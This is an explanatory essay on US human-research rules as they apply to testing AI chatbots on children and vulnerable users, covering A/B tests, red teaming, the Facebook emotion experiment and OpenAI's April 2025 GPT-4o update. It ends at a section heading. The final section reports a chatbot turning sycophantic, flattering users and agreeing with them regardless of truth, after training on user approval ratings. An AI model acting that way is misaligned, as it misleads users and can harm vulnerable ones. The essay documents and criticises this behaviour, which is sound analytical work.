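# Rules for testing AI systems on children and other vulnerable users

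## What the rules for research on children require, and whom they bind

Research ethics, the rules and customs that govern studies on people, gives children extra protection because a child cannot weigh the risks of a study as an adult can and may find it hard to refuse the adults who run it. Makers of AI products also study people, including children. They compare versions of a chatbot on live users, watch children play with talking toys, and look for ways a product could harm a young user. In the United States, the main rules for research on people are in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Subpart A, known as the Common Rule, covers research subjects in general, and Subpart D adds protections for children, but much product testing falls outside both.

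Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, which gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The company wants to test whether the bot should end each reply with a question. For two weeks, a randomly chosen half of its users get replies that end with a question, while the other half keep the old version. One of the users is a fifteen-year-old girl. She may notice the bot asking more questions, but nobody tells her or her parents about the test. Nobody outside the company reviews the plan, and at the end the company keeps the version that brought more people back. A university team running the same comparison on a federal health grant would have to submit the plan to a review board, a committee that must approve a study on people before it starts. The team would normally also need the agreement of a parent and of the girl herself. Which of these duties,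 if any, does the company have?

### A/B tests and red teaming

The company ran an A/B test, an experiment that compares how users behave when they are randomly given different versions of a product. The team first picks a measure, such as the share of users who return within a week. The software then assigns each account to version A or version B by chance, and everything else about the product stays the same. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Drug trials rely on the same reasoning, and it works as well for trivial changes, such as the colour of a button, as for changes that affect users' feelings. Users seldom know that there are two versions or which one they have.

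Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully, to find its faults. A tester might open an account as a thirteen-year-old, ask the chatbot about extreme diets or meeting an adult stranger, keep asking when it declines, and record each reply that could hurt a real child. The simulated child can be an adult, a written prompt or another language model. The method's advantage is that no real child has to read the bad answers, but this also means it cannot show how a real child would react to them.

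### Where the special rules came from

Much of the American system grew out of scandals. At Willowbrook, a New York state institution for disabled children, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis to develop treatments for it. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quotes an article from the American Medical Association's ethics journal that puts the case alongside the Tuskegee study, in which federal researchers withheld syphilis treatment from poor Black men. Willowbrook suggests that a parent's signature is not enough to justify research on a child. The parents had signed, but at times the hepatitis unit was the only part of the crowded institution with free places, so a family that needed one had little real choice.

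Congress created a National Commission in 1974 to work out principles for research on people, and in 1977 the Commission published a report on children. It had to address a dispute over whether anyone may enter a child in a study that cannot help that child. The theologian Paul Ramsey held that no one may, since the child cannot consent and no one else can consent in the child's place. Richard McCormick, also a theologian, answered that a parent may accept a very small risk on the child's behalf, because the child ought to be willing to do that much for others. The Commission took a position between the two, setting a low limit on risk in the usual case and allowing more only for special reasons. It also gave the field the terms "permission" for a parent's agreement and "assent" for a child's, because strictly speaking a person can consent only for himself or herself.

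The Commission's better-known Belmont Report followed in 1979 and set out three general principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. According to Health Information & the Law's *The Common Rule*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought their regulations into line with the report in 1981. HHS issued Subpart D in 1983. The Common Rule dates from 1991, when 15 other agencies joined HHS in adopting the text of Subpart A, according to *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024), a notice by AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency.

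### Minimal risk and the four categories

A board that reviews a study on children must first decide whether the study carries more than minimal risk. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations (eCFR), defines risk as minimal when the harm or discomfort a study might cause is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. HHS notes in its guidance on research with children that measures to prevent harm can affect whether a study stays within that limit.

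The definition of minimal risk does not specify whose daily life is the standard. The separate definition for research on prisoners refers to healthy persons, and the National Commission had tied its own version to healthy children, but the general definition, which also governs Subpart D, mentions neither. If the standard is the particular child's life, children who already live with more danger could be exposed to more in research. That seems perverse, so many ethicists prefer to use the life of the average healthy child. Chatbots that coax users to stay are already part of many teenagers' day. A board that accepted daily life as it is could therefore call the fifteen-year-old's test minimal risk, because she would meet much the same thing in other apps, while a board that used a healthy childhood as the standard might not.

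If the board finds no more than minimal risk, section 46.404 allows it to approve the study once the researchers have made adequate arrangements for the child's assent and the parents' permission. The study must also meet the Common Rule's general criteria, which include keeping risks as low as sound design allows. Most tests of wording or layout would presumably fall in this minimal-risk category.

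If the risk is more than minimal, the next question is whether the child could benefit from the intervention itself. For example, a chatbot that coaches depressed teenagers between therapy sessions might give harmful advice, but it might also help the teenagers who try it. Section 46.405 permits such a study if the expected benefit justifies the risk and the balance of the two is at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives. Under the second condition, a developer could not compare the chatbot with no help at all if a weekly call from a counsellor were available.

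HHS's text of section 46.406 sets narrow terms for research that carries more than minimal risk and offers the participating child no benefit. The risk may be only a minor increase over minimal. The child's experience in the study must be reasonably close to what the child's own medical, psychological, social or educational situation already involves. The study must also be likely to yield knowledge of vital importance about the child's "disorder or condition". A study of how teenagers with an eating disorder respond to a chatbot's remarks about food might qualify. The girl in the A/B test does not fit these terms because she has no disorder that anyone is studying.

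For her, a risky study without benefit could go ahead only under section 46.407, where the local board cannot give final approval. The board must find that the research has a reasonable chance of explaining, preventing or easing a serious threat to children's health or welfare. The Secretary of HHS then consults a panel of experts, gives the public a chance to comment, and decides. Research on whether companion chatbots make children dependent might qualify, but research on making children return to them more often seems unlikely to.

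### Permission and assent

Research in all four categories requires a parent's permission and the child's assent. Permission from one parent is enough, if the board agrees, for minimal-risk research and for riskier research that may benefit the child directly. The other two categories require permission from both parents, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child.

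Researchers must give the parent the same information they would give an adult subject. Under the consent provisions in the eCFR, this includes a statement that the study is research, its purpose and length, the procedures, the foreseeable risks, and the right to stop at any time without penalty. The most important information must come first, and no wording may make people appear to waive their legal rights. Ticking a box to accept a chatbot's terms of service would fall far short of these requirements.

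Assent is the child's own affirmative agreement, so merely going along with instructions is not enough. The board judges whether children are able to assent, either as a group or individually, based on their ages, maturity and psychological state. HHS advises that adolescents who understand about as well as adults should get much the same information, while younger children mainly need an accurate account of what the experience will be like, how long it will take and whether it will hurt. Researchers usually approach the parents first, but in a low-risk school study, such as HHS's example of one on children's responses to music, they may ask the children first and send a form home with those who are willing. Where the board requires assent, a child's refusal overrides a parent's permission.

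There are exceptions. The board can dispense with assent if the children are too young or too impaired for anyone to consult them reasonably, or if the study offers an important health benefit that they cannot get elsewhere. It can also waive both assent and permission on the same grounds as an adult's consent. The general waiver has five conditions:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
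- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in a form that hides who people are;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects or their representatives get further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A company that wanted its A/B test to follow the rules would probably ask for this waiver. It could argue that asking millions of users would be impracticable, and that users who knew about the test would behave differently. A board might accept that argument for a change to the colour of a button. If the change were meant to make a chatbot more engaging to lonely teenagers, the company would find it hard to meet the minimal risk condition. It would also have to consider telling users afterwards, which ordinary A/B tests rarely involve.

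Subpart D has one further waiver, for studies in which a parent's permission would not reasonably protect the child. The regulation's example is neglected or abused children. A study of teenagers who tell a chatbot about violence at home would be an obvious candidate, since a permission form could put them in danger. Researchers who use this waiver must protect the child in some other way, such as with an independent advocate. Wards of the state must have such an advocate whenever they take part in research that poses more than minimal risk and offers them no direct benefit.

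### What is exempt, and for whom

The Common Rule exempts some kinds of research from most of its requirements, but fewer kinds when the subjects are children. One exemption that still applies to children covers research on normal educational practices in established educational settings, provided the study is unlikely to interfere with pupils' learning of required material or with how schools assess teachers. The exemption includes most comparisons of teaching techniques and curricula, and school trials of AI tutors may rely on it.

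The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" does not extend to children. It covers interventions that are brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to leave lasting effects, and that an adult subject agrees to in advance. The regulation's examples include having people play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room. A research team might therefore watch a 19-year-old student play a word game with a chatbot without full review, but would need a board to review the same study with a 15-year-old. Surveys and interviews are also exempt with adults but not with children. Educational tests with children remain exempt, and so does observing their public behaviour, as long as the researchers do not take part, for example by playing with a child and an AI toy.

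Research that reuses identifiable information someone else collected for another purpose can be exempt, even when the information is about children. The information must be publicly available, or researchers must record it so that nobody can readily tell who the people are and must neither contact nor re-identify them. A study of forty thousand teenagers' chat logs with a companion chatbot might therefore not need review if the names were removed, although interviewing forty teenagers about the chatbot would. Software has no exemption of its own. The only one written for consumer products lets companies and researchers run taste tests of food, including on children, if the ingredients are wholesome or at levels known to be safe.

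### Other vulnerable people

Children are one of several groups with rules of their own. Subpart B covers pregnant women, fetuses and newborns. Subpart C covers prisoners, because confinement may keep them from deciding freely. A prisoner or a prisoners' representative must sit on the review board, and most of the other members must have no tie to the prison. The advantages of taking part must not be so great, by prison standards, that they make it hard for a prisoner to weigh the risks, and parole boards must not take participation into account. Research involving prisoners qualifies for the exemptions only if it studies a broader population and includes prisoners incidentally.

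No subpart exists for adults whose judgement is impaired, for example by dementia, psychosis or a severe intellectual disability. HHS's predecessor proposed one in 1978 for people in mental institutions but never completed it. The general duty in section 46.111(b) still applies, and it requires "additional safeguards" in studies whose subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The eCFR text lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people at an economic or educational disadvantage as examples, but does not specify the safeguards. If an adult cannot consent, a legally authorised representative may consent for them, and state law mostly determines who that is. The protection for a man who talks to a chatbot all night during a manic episode therefore depends almost entirely on which safeguards the study's review board thinks of.

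The philosopher Florencia Luna has criticised the practice of listing vulnerable groups. In a 2009 article she argued that vulnerability is better understood as layers than as a label. A label treats every member of a group as equally at risk and misses people who belong to no listed group. Layers depend on a person's situation. Someone can have several at once, and a change in circumstances can remove some of them. On her account, the fifteen-year-old has one layer because of her age and might have others if she is isolated at school, uses the bot mostly at two in the morning, or believes that it cares about her. A seventy-year-old widower could also be isolated, use the bot mostly at that hour, and believe that it cares about him.

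The layered view of vulnerability seems right as a description, and it suits chatbots well because a product can itself add a layer by encouraging dependence. Labels still have a practical advantage, because an outsider can check whether a company tested a product on people under eighteen. It is much harder to establish whether the company tested it on lonely people, and a rule that depended on this would be easy to evade. The phrase "vulnerable user", meaning someone whose age, illness, disability or circumstances make them less able than most to protect their own interests when using a product, is compatible with both views.

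### Whom the rules bind

These requirements apply only to research that the federal rules cover, which depends largely on who funds it. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and only if that agency has formally adopted the rule. AmeriCorps adopted it only in October 2024. Subpart D is narrower, since it applies to research on children that HHS conducts or supports. Other agencies can add their own version, as the Department of Education has done. AmeriCorps adopted a text that matches subpart A alone, although it sponsors evaluations of tutoring programmes.

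The main sanction is also the loss of federal money. Agencies may not spend federal funds on research that breaks the rules, and they can suspend or end a grant. In the summer of 2001, research at Johns Hopkins University came to a halt and the government threatened to suspend the university's funding after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study there, according to Capital News Service's *Child Research Not Threatened by Court Ruling, Groups Assure Maryland Legislature* (2001). A chatbot company with no federal grants has no such funding to lose.

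Privately funded studies can still be bound by rules on human research. HHS notes that the FDA has parallel regulations for research on the products it regulates, and these apply whoever funds the work. A developer that tested an app as a treatment for teenage depression could come under them, because software meant to treat a disease can be a medical device. The developer of a general companion chatbot normally would not, even if depressed teenagers use it. Many universities also promise to hold all their research to the same standards. The University of Maryland Eastern Shore (UMES), for example, applies its human-subject policies regardless of funding source. A company may do the same and hire an outside review board, though the federal rules don't require it to.

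A federally funded test falls under the Common Rule only if it is also "research", which the rule defines as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, that aims to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The A/B test is systematic, but the company would say that it was making a business decision about which version of its own chatbot to keep, not contributing to general knowledge. That argument is plausible but not conclusive, since other developers would also be interested to learn that questions keep teenagers talking. The rule does not settle the matter. Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College notes in its guidance for researchers that the revised rule still leaves "generalizable knowledge" undefined, and it advises each institution to write its own definition.

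The study must also have a human subject, meaning a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, which clearly covers replacing the replies of a girl's chatbot. Red teaming usually has no human subject, because the testers are gathering information about the model. A language model that plays a child is not a living individual, so it is not a human subject either.

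The company in the example therefore has two separate defences. The first is that it takes no federal money and sells nothing the FDA regulates, which is enough almost everywhere in the country. It can also maintain that its test was not research.

### Maryland's exception

Maryland has removed that first defence. In 2001 the state's highest court severely criticised a study of lead paint in Baltimore homes with small children, and the death at Johns Hopkins occurred the same year. The legislature responded in 2002. Under the statute, as given in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, "all research using a human subject" must comply with the federal regulations, including research those regulations would not otherwise cover. New York and Virginia also regulate some research that the federal government does not.

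The Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained the law's effect in a letter to the governor. The law fills a gap that a national bioethics commission had described the year before, when it wrote that an unknown amount of privately funded research was "completely unregulated under the federal system". In Maryland, the rules for prisoners and children also apply, whoever funds the research. The federal exemptions still apply, so a study of normal teaching practice needs no more review in Maryland than elsewhere. The letter quotes federal advice that investigators should not decide for themselves that their own work is exempt, and it treats a reasonable process for such decisions as part of what the law requires.

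If the fifteen-year-old lives in Baltimore, the company can no longer argue that its funding exempts it from the rules. It can still argue that its A/B test is not research, because the statute adopts the federal regulations along with their definitions, and the letter does not discuss that point. If that argument failed, the company would need a board's approval, a parent's permission and the girl's assent, or a proper waiver.

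Enforcement is limited. Maryland's Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful research, but under the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health* may not duplicate federal enforcement or sue after a federal agency has decided not to investigate because it considers an investigation unwarranted. A more unusual provision lets anyone request a review board's minutes, with confidential parts removed. If a board had reviewed a chatbot test, parents could use the minutes to see its reasoning.

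### What federal advisers have said about AI

In 2022 HHS asked its advisory committee on human research, SACHRP, about AI. The committee's response, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), mostly concerns data. AI developers often train systems on records or posts that people created for other reasons, and this reuse frequently falls under the exemption for existing data. The committee wrote that the exemptions date from before such methods were common, and concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in it. Removing names no longer guarantees much privacy, since anyone who combines several datasets may be able to identify the people in them.

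The committee thought that even research that did reach a board would often get a light review. The board would probably find minimal risk, because collecting personal data has become part of everyday life, and waive consent. This is a weakness in the definition of minimal risk, because recording what people do becomes more ordinary as companies do more of it, which makes it easier for researchers to do the same without asking. The committee was also troubled that boards are not allowed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results. A board could consider whether a test upset the girl, but not whether a more compelling chatbot would be bad for teenagers in general.

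SACHRP addressed an argument some people had made that bears directly on product tests: that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not research, because it produces no generalizable knowledge. It accepted this where the algorithm will only ever apply to the original data. Where the developers mean to build a tool for a wider population, it compared the work to developing a diagnostic test and called for the same degree of oversight. The committee added this comparison in October 2022 to advice it had first adopted in July.

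Read broadly, that position would cover much commercial testing, because a company tries out a chatbot on some users in order to release it to others. It would weaken the company's second defence, which is the only one left in Maryland. But the committee was writing about data for algorithms and did not discuss children or A/B tests, and its advice to the Secretary is not binding. A court could easily decline to read the position that broadly.

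Guidance since then has mostly treated AI as a tool for researchers. The National Institutes of Health issued reminders in 2026 on using AI properly in grant applications and research, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI* (2026). Some universities have gone further for studies that their own boards review. Northeastern University, for example, asks investigators to explain risks such as bias and false output when a study on people involves an AI system (*New Form*, 2025). For healthcare, Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the depth of review to how mature an AI project is and how much it could affect people. The same approach could apply to chatbots, where a first trial on teenagers needs more scrutiny than a later change of layout.

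HHS is considering loosening the Common Rule. Its statement of regulatory priorities lists clearer terminology and wider exemptions among the possible changes, which are meant to reduce burden while keeping protections. Gill, a critic of the plan, reported in September 2026 that the department was still working on the proposed rule and wanted to redefine "undue influence", the concept behind the duty to protect vulnerable subjects. Any new exemptions might take a while to apply to research on children, because Subpart D refers to the October 2018 version of the Common Rule. HHS would have to amend that subpart too, and after the last revision of the Common Rule it did not do so until 2024.

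## The Facebook emotion experiment of 2012 and the dispute over company experiments

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site's front page. Facebook did not tell them about the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread between people through text alone. When a scientific journal published the results in 2014, the public reacted angrily. The argument over this real experiment covered most of the questions raised by the imagined chatbot test on a fifteen-year-old.

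### What Facebook changed and what it found

Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, designed the study with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. They published it as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Facebook's ranking algorithm already chose which posts each user saw, and the experiment added a second filter. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. Each time a user in one group loaded the feed, the software hid each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. For another group, it hid negative posts in the same way. Hidden posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, and private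 messages were unaffected.

Each experimental group had its own control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts at random. The controls had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Removing a tenth of the positive posts therefore cut a user's feed by 4.68%, compared with 2.24% for a tenth of the negative posts. The matched controls let the researchers separate the effect of seeing fewer positive posts from the effect of seeing fewer posts overall.

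They then measured the emotional words in users' own posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week. The table shows how each test group's posts differed from those of its matching control group. The value d is that difference in standard deviations, and by convention even 0.2 counts as small.

| Posts hidden | Positive words users wrote | Negative words users wrote |
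|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

These effects are tiny. Users wrote about 200 words each on average, so the largest change was about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and his co-authors argued in their paper that small effects add up on a site of Facebook's size, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day by early 2013. Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of Facebook*, thought the anger was misplaced and doubted that such small changes in wording showed any change in how people felt. But a tiny average effect does not rule out a larger effect on a few people, and Kramer's paper gives no results by age or state of mind.

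Hiding posts also affected how much people wrote. Users who had positive posts hidden wrote 3.3% fewer words, and those who had negative posts hidden wrote 0.3% fewer. This was probably the more useful result for a company that depends on its users' activity. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

Facebook conceded that the experiment may have included users under 18, according to *Facebook Study Sparks Soul-Searching and Ethical Questions* (2014), a Wall Street Journal report that the site Mega.mu republished. The only condition for inclusion in the paper is that a person viewed Facebook in English. Robert Klitzman and Paul Appelbaum, two psychiatrists writing in The Hastings Center's *Facebook's Emotion Experiment* (2014), pointed out that users give their age when they join, so the company could easily have left minors out. Facebook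 has not said how many minors, if any, took part.

### How the study escaped review

Cornell's review board never judged whether the experiment was acceptable. In a statement collected in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the university said that Hancock and Guillory had joined initial discussions, analysed results and helped write the paper, but had no access to user data. Because Facebook had run the research independently, the board concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" and that it had nothing to review. The paper, however, credits all three authors with designing the research.

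The journal required a review board's approval. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the article, said the authors had told her they had it. As she understood it, the board had treated the data as already existing, because Facebook alters feeds all the time under its user agreement. She decided not to second-guess the board. She later told the Wall Street Journal that she had relied on Cornell's judgement and that Cornell seemed to have relied on Facebook's. Andrew Ledvina, a data scientist at Facebook from early 2012, told the newspaper that no internal review board oversaw the studies and that his team could run almost any test that did not annoy users.

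James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, criticized Cornell's reasoning in a July 2014 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They argued that if academics can design an experiment and leave the manipulation to a company, any university can avoid the Common Rule by outsourcing. Klitzman and Appelbaum added that, under federal guidance, at least one institution in a joint study should count as engaged in it, so that at least one board reviews the plan. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer who became the experiment's best-known defender, agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its board to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University we didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment*.

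Meyer may well be right about the law, but then the gap is in the rules as well as in Cornell's reading of them. Researchers have continued to use similar reasoning. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries* reports an experiment run through the A/B testing tool of Meta, Facebook's parent company. A board at the University of Texas at Austin found the experiment exempt, and approved it without participants' consent because the researchers saw only aggregate figures. Vaccine advertisements are a mild intervention, but the same reasoning would apply equally to a harsher one because it concerns what researchers see.

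PNAS published an expression of concern in July 2014. Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop the Cornell authors from using the data. The journal stood by its decision to publish, but Verma was concerned that the data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

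The researchers claimed in their paper that users gave "informed consent for this research" by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed its own complaint with the FTC, documents in *In re: Facebook* (2014) that the policy in force in January 2012 did not mention research. Facebook added a reference to research in May 2012, four months after the experiment. *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reports the company's response that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services, whatever word the policy used. Even the later wording would not have met the federal consent standard.

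### Consent and review, whoever runs the test

The critics argued that a person's interest in not being an unwitting subject does not depend on who pays for the study. Grimmelmann and Henry conceded that the Common Rule did not directly bind Facebook, but they treated it as a minimum standard for research on people and said the company had fallen far below it. They also argued that failing to disclose research can be a deceptive trade practice, because a reasonable customer would want to know about it.

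The letter proposes a line between routine, minimal-risk product testing, which would not always need a review board's approval, and more significant research. Projects that involve psychological manipulation, deception or vulnerable groups would always need review. A company could have consent waived on the same conditions as a university. *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) extends the argument to the dating site OkCupid, which had told some users that they were compatible with people its own algorithm rated as poor matches.

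The two professors also invoked Maryland's 2002 research law. They told the state's Attorney General that Facebook and OkCupid were in "blatant violation" of it, MediaPost reported. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* called the results of the professors' reading of the law "nonsensical". Facebook's position was weaker here than that of the imagined chatbot company, because after publishing in PNAS it could hardly deny that it aimed to contribute to general knowledge. Unfortunately, this means that a company strengthens its legal defence by not publishing its results.

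### The defence: comparing is better than imposing

That consequence troubled the defenders too. Meyer and more than thirty other ethicists wrote in *Nature* that it "makes no one better off" to let companies study users for profit but penalise them for sharing what they learn. Nicholas Christakis, a sociologist at Yale, told the Wall Street Journal that Facebook was under attack because it had published its research instead of keeping it secret.

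Meyer (2015) makes the full argument in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*. Companies, hospitals and governments constantly introduce new practices, and the law seldom requires evidence of safety first, except in fields such as drugs. A company can give everyone version A or give everyone version B, so Meyer thinks it is a mistake to be more suspicious when the company gives A to half and B to the other half and compares the results. She calls this mistake the "A/B illusion". She argues that responsible innovators test continuously and sometimes have a duty to do so.

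In one of her examples, Pearson Education randomly assigned schools to one of three versions of its instructional software. Two showed encouraging messages as students worked on problems, and the third showed none. Critics condemned the test when they learned of it. Yet nobody had objected to the earlier software, which had no messages, and probably nobody would have objected if Pearson had added them for everyone. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) observe in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that Pearson might have given every student the worse version if it had followed its instincts.

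The argument works for Pearson because either version was reasonable to give a student. It works less well for OkCupid, which could hardly have defended giving everyone false compatibility scores. Facebook falls in between. It was already filtering feeds without knowing how this affected people, and some researchers suspected that friends' good news made users unhappy, so there was a real question to answer. But nothing suggests that the company was planning to launch a feed without the cheerful posts. A company's freedom to give everyone a version does little to justify giving it to some users if the company would not have given it to everyone.

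### What people object to

In 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues tested whether the A/B illusion is common. They recruited participants through two online platforms and from the staff of a US health system. Each participant read about one decision and rated its appropriateness from 1 to 5. In the first study, with 413 people, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections. Participants read that the director either prints safety precautions on doctors' badges, hangs them on posters, or assigns patients at random to one or the other. The badge scored 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

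The pattern recurred in most of the other settings, usually more weakly. For ways of enrolling employees in retirement plans, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment. For basic income, the objection rates did not differ significantly. Clinicians reacted much as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers coded people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody in those stories had been asked either.

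Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn had reached the opposite conclusion about companies, finding that people do not dislike a corporate experiment more than they dislike its worst condition. They had the same people rate both policies, then compared each person's lower rating with the ratings of the experiment. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explains why this matters with an example about dessert. Suppose 30% of diners cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Each dessert is bad for 30% of diners, but 60% would object to an experiment that might serve either, even if none of them dislikes experiments.

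Each person in the study by Meyer and colleagues had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how individuals would have rated both policies. They asked 99 new participants to rate both, found a correlation of 0.33 between the ratings, and used it to pair up the original ratings. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was then 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the worse policy, so the special dislike of experiments had disappeared. It remained in the other two scenarios, about the hospital director and a doctor choosing between drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to the wording, since only the experimental versions described a director withholding a known life-saving measure or a doctor unsure how to treat patients. Meyer's team did not accept that their analysis was at fault, and Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) later maintained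 in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* that the dislike is real.

The disagreement matters less for Facebook than it might seem, because both groups expect people to object when one of the versions being tested is itself objectionable, and secretly hiding friends' good news could reasonably be considered so. In a survey that Grimmelmann and Henry cite, 57% of respondents who knew of the experiment would not have wanted someone they cared about to take part. These studies don't settle how people feel about experiments on children, since none of the nine settings that Meyer and colleagues used was specifically about children.

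### Whether the defence holds for children

Meyer and colleagues base much of their case on the point that consent is equally absent whether a company compares two versions or imposes one. This is also true of children. Neither the fifteen-year-old nor her parents have given informed agreement to a chatbot that asks questions or to one that doesn't. But an adult has at least chosen the service and can judge whether to leave it, which gives the company some licence to change things, while a child's choice gives it much less. If nobody has properly agreed to either version, the sensible response is to examine both more closely, and the defence offers no way of doing that. Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

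The defence of company experiments is still partly right. If a company is going to release a feature to all its teenage users, trying it on a few of them first exposes fewer to harm, provided that the company looks for harm and stops if it finds any. In 2012 Facebook at least measured something related to mood. The imagined chatbot company measured only how many users came back, so if the questions kept lonely teenagers awake talking to the bot, the company would count that as a success. An experiment of that kind is no more responsible than an untested release, and may be less so, because it helps the company find the version that is hardest to stop using.

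Under Subpart D, a board would first have had to decide whether the Facebook experiment carried more than minimal risk. Fiske relayed the argument that Facebook adjusts feeds every day anyway, which would make the experiment part of ordinary life. Klitzman and Appelbaum doubted this because the experiment aimed to alter mood, which can affect drinking, appetite, schoolwork and suicidality. They admitted it was unclear whether the experiment had such effects. The measured results suggest that it did not for most people, but a board has to decide before it has results. If the board found more than minimal risk, the study would have been as hard to approve as a risky version of the test on the fifteen-year-old, and for the same reasons.

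Klitzman and Appelbaum proposed excluding children from experiments meant to manipulate mood. This would have placed almost no burden on Facebook in 2012. As a general policy for product testing, however, it would give teenagers features that the company had tried only on adults.

### Company review boards

Facebook changed its procedures. By mid-2014 it said that proposed studies went through three internal reviews, one of them on privacy, and that a panel drawn from 50 internal experts examined research "beyond routine product testing". Luckerson (2014) reported in *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* that the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, acknowledged in October that it had mishandled the study, and he promised further changes. Under the new guidelines, a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff would review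 studies of emotions or of people of a particular age more closely.

This was more than Ledvina had described, and it singled out the two features that made the 2012 experiment troubling. But the reviewers were still employees, and the exception for routine product testing could cover most A/B tests, including the one on the fifteen-year-old. Grimmelmann and Henry had asked for a group that included user representatives, issued refusals that management could not overturn, and opened its records to outside auditors. Klitzman and Appelbaum suggested sending plans to a respected independent board.

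No nationwide rule in the United States requires such review. President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments had favoured extending the Common Rule to private research well before the Facebook study, according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014). But the prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, and that most of the studies carried little risk. Senator Mark Warner, who asked the FTC to investigate the experiment in 2014, later sponsored the DETOUR Act, a bill to require review boards for some experiments of this kind.

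Federal research rules do not require companies to publish the decisions of voluntary review panels, so outsiders learn about those decisions mainly from company statements and former employees. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing such work. If the researchers' account is right, internal review was protecting the company from what its studies of children might reveal.

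## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: an A/B test on chatbot users

In April 2025 OpenAI tried several new versions of its chatbot, ChatGPT, on some of its users and then gave everyone the version those users had liked best. It started to withdraw that version four days after the release began. The chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right, and the A/B test had not revealed this. Outsiders know far more about this test than about most, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

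### What OpenAI changed

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training such a model, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the chatbot's personality.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

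The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to reward agreement. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What each check showed

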